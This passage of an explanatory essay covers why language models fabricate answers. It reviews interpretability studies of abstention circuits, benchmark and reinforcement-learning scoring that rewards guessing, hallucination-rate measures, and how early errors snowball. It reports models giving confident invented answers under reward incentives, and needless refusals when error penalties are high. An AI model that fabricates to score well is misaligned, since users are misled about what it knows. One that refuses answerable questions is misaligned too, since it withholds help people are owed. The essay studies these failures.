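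The remaining components make up the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's attention heads and MLPs, ranging from 2.0% in Gemma 3 12B to 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B. The contributions of these components, together with κ, had the same sign as the full margin for 88.4% of test questions.

The names of the two groups are easy to misread because the gates depend on the difference between a component's average contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It favours answering in both cases, but it counts as abstention-promoting because its contribution is larger where the model should abstain. By the same rule, a component that contributes nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting,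 even though it favours abstaining only when the model should abstain.

Some of the evidence on timing does not depend on these labels. Nguyen and colleagues added up the contributions layer by layer on unanswerable questions. When the model correctly abstained, the running total rose through the first 80% of the layers and then fell sharply. When it answered, the total rose until about 90% of the way through and then fell, but not far enough for the model to abstain. They conclude from this that abstention signals arrive late and are often too weak.

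The model may detect the problem early even if the total falls late, because each contribution includes only what a component adds directly to the final scores. If an early component detects a missing document and passes this on to a later one, the effect appears under the later one. Ferrando and colleagues found their clearest features for unknown names in the middle layers, so it seems at least as likely that the model detects the problem in the early or middle layers and that this affects the answer only later.

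### Removing and amplifying them

In eight of the ten models, removing the abstention-promoting components turned about as many abstentions into answers (9.2% of test questions on average) as answers into abstentions (9.5%). If the two groups of components simply had opposite effects, removal should have shifted decisions towards answering. Across all ten models, the averages were 17.1% and 7.8%, but Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini account for the difference.

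Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models switch from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of questions and the other way on only 3.4%, although it should have made them abstain more. The AUROC of the margin fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.069 when Nguyen and colleagues removed equally many random components from outside the circuit. They conclude that the commitment-promoting components maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. A possible reason for these results is that the classification rule can place real abstention signals in this group.

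Amplification fits the labels better. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the components' outputs by factors of up to 3 and measured both errors on the test questions:

| Components amplified | Answers to unanswerable questions | Abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each kind of amplification reduced one error but increased the other by about as much, so the models got no better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Removing the commitment-promoting components led to more answers, and so did amplifying them, which is hard to explain as a simple contest between two groups of components.

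At factors of 10 and above, the two groups of components behaved differently. Strongly amplifying the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but when the abstention-promoting ones were amplified a thousandfold, the models still answered many unanswerable questions. In most models, the rate of answering them returned almost to its original level. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that the abstention components cannot guarantee abstention on their own. I would give this result less weight than those at moderate factors, because at a factor this large the rescaling step in the next layer removes nearly everything except the amplified output, which puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

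### Using the circuit to decide when to abstain

The circuit contains useful information that the margin loses. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the separate contributions whether a question was answerable. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin. A similar network that used random components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin. A linear formula gained 10.6 points, so most of the improvement comes from keeping the contributions separate instead of adding them up.

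Most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals. Abstentions on answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The test used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the overall accuracy implies that answers to unanswerable ones fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. The policy therefore reduces fabrication less than the 12.2-point gain suggests. It also worked on two benchmarks it had not been trained on, with an average gain of 6.9 points, and improved decisions in two larger models with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

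The study tested only models with published parameters, and even the largest may differ from the strongest commercial systems. It also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the population of a real town, which counts as answerable even if the model never learned the figure. Many of the fabrications described in earlier sections therefore fall outside its scope.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin before the first token, and its sign matched the complete answer 97.6% of the time. In most of the exceptions, the model began a substantive answer and then changed course. The first token is a good predictor for the short factual questions in these benchmarks, but a much weaker one for a list of twenty references, where the model may begin with papers it has learned and start inventing only at the ninth.

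### Whether a model knows that it is fabricating

Nguyen and colleagues describe unsupported commitment as a failure of control rather than knowledge, in which the model has signs that the question is unanswerable but these signs do not determine the answer. In Anthropic's account of the Karpathy error, by contrast, the familiar name suppressed the "can't answer" features, so the sign of ignorance was itself weak. Both mechanisms could occur in different cases, but only the first resembles knowing that an answer has no support.

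Even a signal that predicts errors well may not represent falsehood. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something about the subject. They asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model 12,293 factual questions, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer. They classed a wrong answer as associated if the blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. One example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears with him in training text. They classed other wrong answers as unassociated, such as a random city for a person the model had learned nothing about.

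They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict from internal activity whether an answer is wrong. For Llama 3, the probes detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but associated errors with only 0.58 to 0.69. Part of this gap comes from how they sorted the errors, because one of the probes read the same attention that they had blocked to sort them. But detecting errors from the probability of the answer token gave a similar gap, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49.

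Training the model to decline gave similar results. After training on unassociated errors, Llama 3 declined 82% of new questions of that kind. But it declined questions that had led to associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for such questions to only 33%.

Unassociated errors are the closest to fabrication as defined here, and they made up 84% of Llama 3's wrong answers, so the good detection results are relevant. But the share of associated errors rose from 1% for the least popular subjects to 14% for the most popular, and people may ask about popular subjects more often. On those subjects, a model's internal activity may look much the same whether it is right or wrong.

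Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer even though the right one can be found inside it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried to decode the first token of the correct answer from the middle layers of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted the token as readable only if it scored higher than the first tokens of other answers to the same type of question, such as other birthplaces. In a substantial share of failures, the correct token was readable but a different token had the highest final score.

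For most of the models, raising the correct token's support to a level typical of successful answers made that token the top choice in most failures, but most of the complete answers were still wrong. Ruscio and Thompson therefore write about what is "decodable" rather than what the model knows. A trained probe can find a pattern that the model never uses, and even an intervention that changes the output shows only that the altered numbers affect it.

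In the abstract of *Do I Know This Entity?* on the ICLR website, Ferrando and colleagues write that the features show that models can have self-knowledge. In the other version, they write that the features suggest that models might have it, and that it may be specific to recalling facts. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because a feature that distinguishes LeBron James from Wilson Brown records familiarity with a name, and the model made the Karpathy error even though it had registered his name as familiar.

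A feature that is active during invented answers on any subject would be direct evidence that a model represents them as invented. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* searched for one among 32,768 autoencoder features. It found features that marked refusals, but those most associated with wrong answers responded to topics, phrasing and the format of an attempted answer. The autoencoder may have missed such a feature, and larger models may have one. The other studies mostly examined activity before the answer began, so they cannot establish whether a model represents the lack of support for a particular name or number while writing it.

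## How scoring and later training reward guessing

Many of the models that Nguyen and colleagues examined answered questions despite internal signs that the questions were unanswerable. Post-training can change how a model acts on such signs, and developers judge post-training largely by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still invent answers after this stage because most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

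### When a guess beats an abstention

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, however small the chance of being right. For example, a model that guesses 10,000 birthdays it has never learned can expect about 27 points instead of zero.

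*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this for any set of beliefs about the answer. The proof assumes a finite list of possible answers and a grader who accepts at least one of them, so there is always an answer that might earn credit. If a question has no right answer, guessing and abstaining both score zero.

This kind of grading also discourages vague answers. If the question is about someone's birthday, "September 30" might earn a point, but "sometime in autumn" earns nothing even when it is true.

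Now let a wrong answer cost L points. The answer is worth p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Examiners can create the same incentive by giving L/(1 + L) points for an abstention instead of deducting L points for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a correct answer earns 1, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

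No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, since inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than overstating how many people an elevator can carry. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" with a penalty of 1.

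### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table use the formula above.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

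o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses more than 2/49 of a point (about 0.04), the other model scores higher. If each loses a full point, both models score below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

A later run for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* had the same pattern. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the prompt said there was no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate than o4-mini, so the original gap in accuracy came from abstention rather than missing knowledge.

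### What benchmarks give for "I don't know"

The same paper surveys ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. Nine give essentially no credit for abstaining. These include the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which have no "I don't know" option; several sets of mathematics problems; the programming benchmark SWE-bench; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions.

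The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Answering "I don't know" may therefore score lower than giving a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Calibration error doesn't measure fabrication, because a model that answered every question wrong but stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

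The survey covers only the tests that leaderboards display, which are a small share of those that exist. HELM, the Stanford project behind one of the four leaderboards, contains hundreds of tests, and some give credit for declining to answer. In one, a Christian and a Muslim flee a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell.

Binary grading rewards guessing much more on multiple-choice questions than in programming, even though abstaining scores zero in both. A blind guess on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, is right 10% of the time, but a blind guess at a software repair almost never passes the tests.

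### Human raters and new facts

Benchmarks mostly influence training indirectly, by affecting which methods and models developers keep, while post-training rewards change the model directly.

Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences reduces hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise those errors, but an invented page number is harder to catch, and a complete answer looks more useful than an incomplete one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined preference data used in post-training and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

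The threshold formula can include raters who miss errors. Suppose they catch a wrong answer with probability d and otherwise reward it as if it were right. An answer that is certainly wrong then scores (1 − d) − dL on average, which is positive whenever d is below 1/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, an invented answer has a positive average score, however unlikely it is to be right, if raters catch fewer than half of the errors. With a penalty of 3, the same is true if they catch fewer than a quarter. Language models used as judges also miss errors, sometimes marking long, incorrect solutions to mathematical problems as correct.

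Fine-tuning can encourage fabrication even without rewarding guessing. If the example answers contain facts that the model never learned in pretraining, fine-tuning still trains it to state them, and it may learn more generally to answer without support. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information lowered the hallucination rate at first and raised it later. The model learned the examples with new facts more slowly, and its errors increased as it learned them, so stopping early avoided much of the increase.

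### Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version, the model writes a group of responses to one problem, and training makes each response more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's average. Suppose a group of 16 has one right answer, 13 wrong ones and two abstentions:

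| Response | Reward minus average, errors cost 0 | Reward minus average, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.94 | +1.75 |
| Wrong answer | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| Abstention | −0.06 | +0.75 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages abstaining exactly as much as answering wrongly. If every training problem has a solution, abstaining is never rewarded, so training does nothing to preserve it for problems that have no solution.

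Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) measured this side effect in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They wrote maths problems that were unanswerable because information was missing or ambiguous, and found that standard reinforcement learning could cut models' refusal rate on them by more than 80%. Making such problems 10% of the training set largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement extended to factual questions, which suggests that the models had learned more than how to spot a defective maths problem.

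Other researchers have changed the reward instead of the problems. In *TruthRL*, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On four benchmarks that depend on factual knowledge, this reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

A penalty for errors can also be too large. A model that is right 30% of the time on every problem averages −0.4 points per answer when each error loses 1 point, so training pushes it towards abstaining on everything. Once it always abstains, it produces no right answers to learn from. The penalty therefore has to suit the model's current ability as well as the harm an error would do.

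Rewarding stated confidence avoids this problem. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

c − (c − q)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right and by reporting its chances accurately. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse in their experiments, while this reward improved it with no loss of accuracy. It does not stop a model from naming a birthday it never learned, but the date should come with a confidence near 0.3%, which makes it a labelled guess instead of a fabrication, provided the user gets to see the number.

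### What a hallucination rate is a share of

Published rates differ partly because they use different denominators. The 26% and 75% on SimpleQA are shares of all questions, while Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, AA-Omniscience, excludes questions the model got right from the denominator.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The models have no search tool, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model sorts the answers into c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions. (This p is a count, not the probability used above.) The two main measures are

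net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct. A partially correct answer, such as "25" when the correct answer is 24.8, scores the same as an abstention.

The choice of denominator makes a large difference to the two SimpleQA models:

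| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26% | 75% |
| Questions it attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Questions it did not get right | 33% | 99% |

A model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience can rise even if it makes no new errors, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to ten of the questions it abstained on, it still gives 20 wrong answers, but the rate rises to 20/30, or 67%. A model can therefore lead in accuracy and still have one of the highest hallucination rates.

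GPT-5.5 was such a case in April 2026, when it had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions the model didn't get right, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* (2026) divided 86 by 57 and reported 1.51 wrong answers for every right one, but the correct figure is about 0.65.

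A low hallucination rate can be just as misleading. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. Kalai and colleagues give a reason why a small model might do well on this measure. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

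### Rates in late 2026

The most recent AA-Omniscience results, from the start of November 2026, use a revised set of 3,000 questions. The table combines them with earlier results. Most of the wrong-answer shares and some other values are calculated from the published figures and may be off by about a point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
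| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score. Carbon gets fewer questions right but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers, so it ranks above Fable only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.54.

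A third model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Argon is not among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but that claim is based on the net score, which also depends on accuracy.

The best net score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 (Claude 4.1 Opus) to 33 in March 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44 in September (GPT-6 Astra). Carbon's 54 is not strictly comparable, because the revision removed questions that had become too easy, and most models scored lower on the new set. The ranking may already be out of date, since PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has passed Carbon on Artificial Analysis' broader Intelligence Index.

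Much of the rise in net scores came from better recall. The Decoder attributes most of GPT-5.5's 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 to it. But recall alone can't explain Carbon's low error rate, because Carbon got fewer questions right than Fable 5.1. Carbon declined to answer or only partially answered more than a third of the questions.

These figures don't indicate how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues selected questions that were hard for current models, and few users tell a model to answer only when it is confident. HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, is closer to normal use. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a hallucination rate of about 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 without web search and about 30% with it. More reasoning did not always help, because it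 led to longer answers with more claims that could be wrong. These results are from February 2026, and several generations of models have appeared since.

### How much the incentives explain

The best causal evidence concerns rewards during training. In experiments by Song and colleagues and in the studies of alternative rewards, changing the problems or the reward made models abstain more or less often. OpenAI's training of GPT-5 to admit that an image was missing supports the same conclusion, although OpenAI did not publish a comparison in which only that training differed.

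The claim about benchmarks also depends on public scores affecting what developers reward or adopt. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tests part of this claim with a simple method for reducing errors. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, the same model judges whether the two answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't.

| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Net score, before → after |
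|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

For all four models, a developer who chose by accuracy would reject this method, and one who used a penalty of 1 would adopt it. This supports the claim that the choice of score can decide which methods developers keep. The experiment did not measure how often developers choose this way, and it trained no models. Kalai and colleagues themselves write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

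This account explains only part of the models' history. Their developers have all competed on much the same leaderboards, yet in April 2026 the hallucination rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 86% for GPT-5.5. A shared pressure cannot by itself explain a 50-point difference. GPT-5-thinking-mini already abstained on half of SimpleQA while accuracy still dominated the rankings, so a developer can resist the pressure if it is willing to lose a point or two of accuracy. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, and an explanation that stresses public benchmarks can draw attention away from the rewards a company chooses for itself.

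Scoring has also begun to change. Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience in the Intelligence Index it launched in January 2026. In version 5 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 27 October, the benchmark counts for 15% of the score, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. Even with the smaller weight on hallucinations, a model that gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 50% raises its score with another guess only if that guess is more than two-thirds likely to be right. But most of the other eight tests still treat an abstention as a failure, according to the scoring table on Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page.

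Some models have begun to abstain much more often since January, as the incentive account predicts. This is only a correlation, because developers were also changing their training methods during those months, and some had started doing so before January.

The account also assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right. A penalty sets the threshold for answering, but the model must still judge which answers fall below it. Cheang and colleagues had little success training a model to avoid errors based on strong associations. For these errors, better scoring may just replace wrong answers with needless refusals. Scoring also cannot explain why base models invent facts, which is a result of pretraining according to the singleton-rate theorem.

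Another objection is commercial. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in 2025 that people used to confident answers would abandon a chatbot that often said it didn't know. If so, developers would have a reason to reward guessing even if every leaderboard penalised it. The objection is weaker for a model like Carbon, which abstains more than its rivals but still answers most of these deliberately hard questions correctly. It is weaker still for users in law or medicine, who bear the consequences of a wrong answer.

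## Why an answer is not checked as it is written

A penalty for wrong answers favors checking, but ordinary text generation has no checking step. The program only adds tokens and never deletes or changes one. A model that has written half of an invented DOI can correct the mistake only by writing more text, such as "Sorry, that number is wrong". It will write that only if it is a probable continuation, and it seldom is, because published documents rarely state a figure and retract it in the next line.

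Before each token, the model computes some information relevant to checking its answer, including the internal signals that favour abstaining. But it uses this information to score the next token, and nothing requires it to go back and test a claim it has finished writing. Once a false claim is in the text, every later token depends on that claim, just as it depends on the user's question.

### How an early mistake grows

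In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In the first set, the models had to say whether a number was prime, and it always was. In the second, they had to say whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. In the third, they had to say whether one city could be reached from another using a list of 12 flights among 14 cities, and it never could.

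GPT-4 began 95.7% of its answers with "Yes" or "No" before explaining, and ChatGPT 98.4%. Finding a factor or tracing a route takes several steps, and theoretical work suggests that a transformer cannot do them all while computing a single token. The first word was therefore partly a guess. GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time and ChatGPT 60%, and each wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime on the grounds that 13 × 745 = 9,677, although the product is 9,685.

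Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claim from each justification and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67%. Zhang and colleagues call it snowballing when a model commits to an early mistake and then, to stay consistent, makes further mistakes that it would not otherwise make.

The figures for primes may overstate the models' ability to recognize false factors. The right answer about every false factor was "No", so a model that tended to answer "No" to questions about numbers would do well, and GPT-4 had already answered "No" for three-quarters of the primes when asked whether each was prime. That tendency can't explain the flight results, because GPT-4 said "Yes" to 88% of the impossible routes, then found the error in 94% of those cases when asked about the individual flights.

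Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the average error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4, so most of the original errors came from answering too early. Snowballing still occurred within the reasoning. In 55 of the 58 mistakes that GPT-4 still made, it relied on a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

### Snowballing in later models

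In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), Chakrabarti looked for the same effect in long factual answers from open models. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. Hard topics could produce runs of unsupported claims without any snowballing, so Chakrabarti also compared claims only within answers that contained both kinds. This only partly controls for difficulty, because an answer about a famous author may still have an obscure stretch about her childhood where several claims are unsupported for the same reason.

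Even taken at face value, the effect is moderate. At the top of that range, 29% of claims that follow a supported claim are unsupported, compared with 50% of those that follow an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.71. If each claim depended only on the one before it, about 37% of the claims in a long answer would be unsupported, compared with 29% if errors did not affect later claims.

Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because the error rate rises by a larger percentage between the start and end of their answers. The absolute rates, calculated here from the published figures for one benchmark, do not support that conclusion:

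| Model | Unsupported claims at the start | At the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27% | 49% | 23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 42% | 20 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 34% | 15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 28% | 17 |

The largest model makes fewer unsupported claims at the end of an answer than the two smallest make at the start. Its percentage increase is large mainly because it starts from a low rate. But all six models get worse as the answer goes on, which matters for long reports and lists of references.

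The study also suggests why a model might not detect its own errors. At the first unsupported claim, the model's probabilities spread over more tokens, a sign of uncertainty, but this spread halved within a single token. The gap between its probabilities and a stronger model's took three to five tokens to halve. Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy, which is high when repeated answers differ in meaning. It was 28 to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another one than for the first in a run. These later claims were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones, so a check that depends on the model's uncertainty would miss many unsupported claims.

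Chakrabarti tested whether the first error causes the later ones by changing the token probabilities while the model was writing. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74%. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the method used a stronger model's probabilities to decide which tokens to suppress. Chakrabarti kept the average gap between the two models constant, but the stronger model's probabilities could still have made particular false words less likely.

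A simpler intervention is to hide the earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes long tasks in which models perform worse after seeing their own past errors. When Gemma 3 12B could see only the most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. This works only if later steps don't need the older text, so it would not suit an essay whose conclusion depends on its first paragraph.

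Models also make mistakes about facts that they can state correctly when asked separately. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 problems to two versions of Qwen3 4B, one of them a reasoning model. When an answer was wrong, a much larger model located the faulty step and, if the fault was a false fact, rewrote it as a separate question for the small model. The small model answered that question correctly in nearly 70% of the samples with hallucinations. The separate question may have been easier because it pointed directly to the doubtful fact. The problems came from a dataset that the same researchers used for mathematical training, so the share could differ for names and dates.

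*PHRBench* (2026) tests newer and larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by adding a false statement to a question about science or programming. Across 18 models, accuracy was on average 7.7 percentage points lower than with a true statement in the same place. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%. Models could accept the false statement, work around it or correct it, but they rarely corrected it and then reached the right answer. Within several model families, the larger models lost more accuracy but also corrected the statement more often. Part of the difference in accuracy may exist because the true statements helped. The researchers supplied the false statements, so the results show how models handle a false premise in general, including one invented by an earlier step in an automated process.

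### Producing an answer and judging one

Judging an answer can be much easier than producing it. Finding a factor of 10,403 by trying the primes in order takes 26 attempts, ending at 101, while checking the answer 101 × 103 takes one multiplication. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that producing valid text is in some sense harder than judging it, because a model that produces text must implicitly judge every candidate.

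Early chatbots often failed to use this advantage. In September 2023 ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often a model's judgement agreed with its own answer. A model that approves everything would agree with itself every time, so they sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, or had the model choose between two options in random order. Random choices would then agree half the time. GPT-4 averaged 75.8%, but its rate depended heavily on the task:

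| Task | GPT-4's agreement with itself |
|---|---|
| Factual questions answered from memory | 95.3% |
| Rewriting text in a given style | 94.3% |
| Addition and subtraction | 75.6% |
| Changing one number to make an equation true | 62.0% |
| Writing as an assigned persona despite a conflicting task | 52.0% |

Agreement was lower in arithmetic than on questions answered from memory. A model can redo arithmetic, but the prompts called for an immediate "True" or "False", which left no room to do so. Agreement also differs from accuracy. If a model has learned a wrong date of birth, it can give that date and then confirm it, which counts as perfect agreement.

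*RankAlign* (2025) measures the gap more finely, using many candidate answers to each question. It calculates the correlation between the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), that the model gives each candidate when producing an answer and the log-odds it gives when judging that candidate. If the correlation were perfect, asking the model to judge its answers would add nothing, because the judgements would repeat the ranking that produced them. A review is useful only if it disagrees with the original answer and is more often right when it does.

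On hard questions, the gap between models' ability to answer and their ability to judge other models' answers may widen as models improve. *UQ* (2025), which assesses models on unsolved questions, reports a noisy trend in this direction. Better answering does not guarantee better judging. For example, OpenAI's o3 was a stronger judge than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When a model lacks the fact it needs, judging an answer is no easier than giving one. The proof about unseen birthdays showed that any rule for telling true dates from false ones is then wrong half the time on average. Suppose a model writes 100 references, of which 60 are real and 40 invented. A reviewer who looks them up might catch 36 of the invented ones and wrongly reject 3 real ones, which leaves 4 false references among 61, or 7%. If the model instead reviews them from the same memory and rejects 5% of each kind, 38 false references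 remain among 95, which is still 40% even though the list has been checked.

### The same error under another name

In the snowballing study, the model first defended an answer and later replied to a new question, so the wording changed along with the source of the claim. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) kept the error the same and changed only whose message contained it. Tsui put a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued.

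The test uses 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems and 448 harder problems. GPT-4.1 wrote the errors for the school problems, while the harder ones contain genuine errors by language models. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own)/(accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but only 20% of the time after its own therefore has a blind spot of 75%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. For two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 52.5% and 41.4%.

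The models could often correct the error when it came from a user, so missing knowledge is not the main explanation. But the two conditions differ in more than who appears to have written the error. A user's message requires a reply, whereas "The answer is 3" already looks like a complete answer, so the most probable next step may be to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of the position in the conversation.

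Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without further training. In the table, accuracy is averaged over the three sets of problems. The last column gives the result for the matching reasoning model, or for the same model with its reasoning mode on.

| Model | Own error, nothing added | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
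| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

After "Wait", the model has to keep writing, and because the word usually comes before a change of mind, a correction is likely to follow. But every problem in these sets contained an error, so we can't infer from the improvement how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

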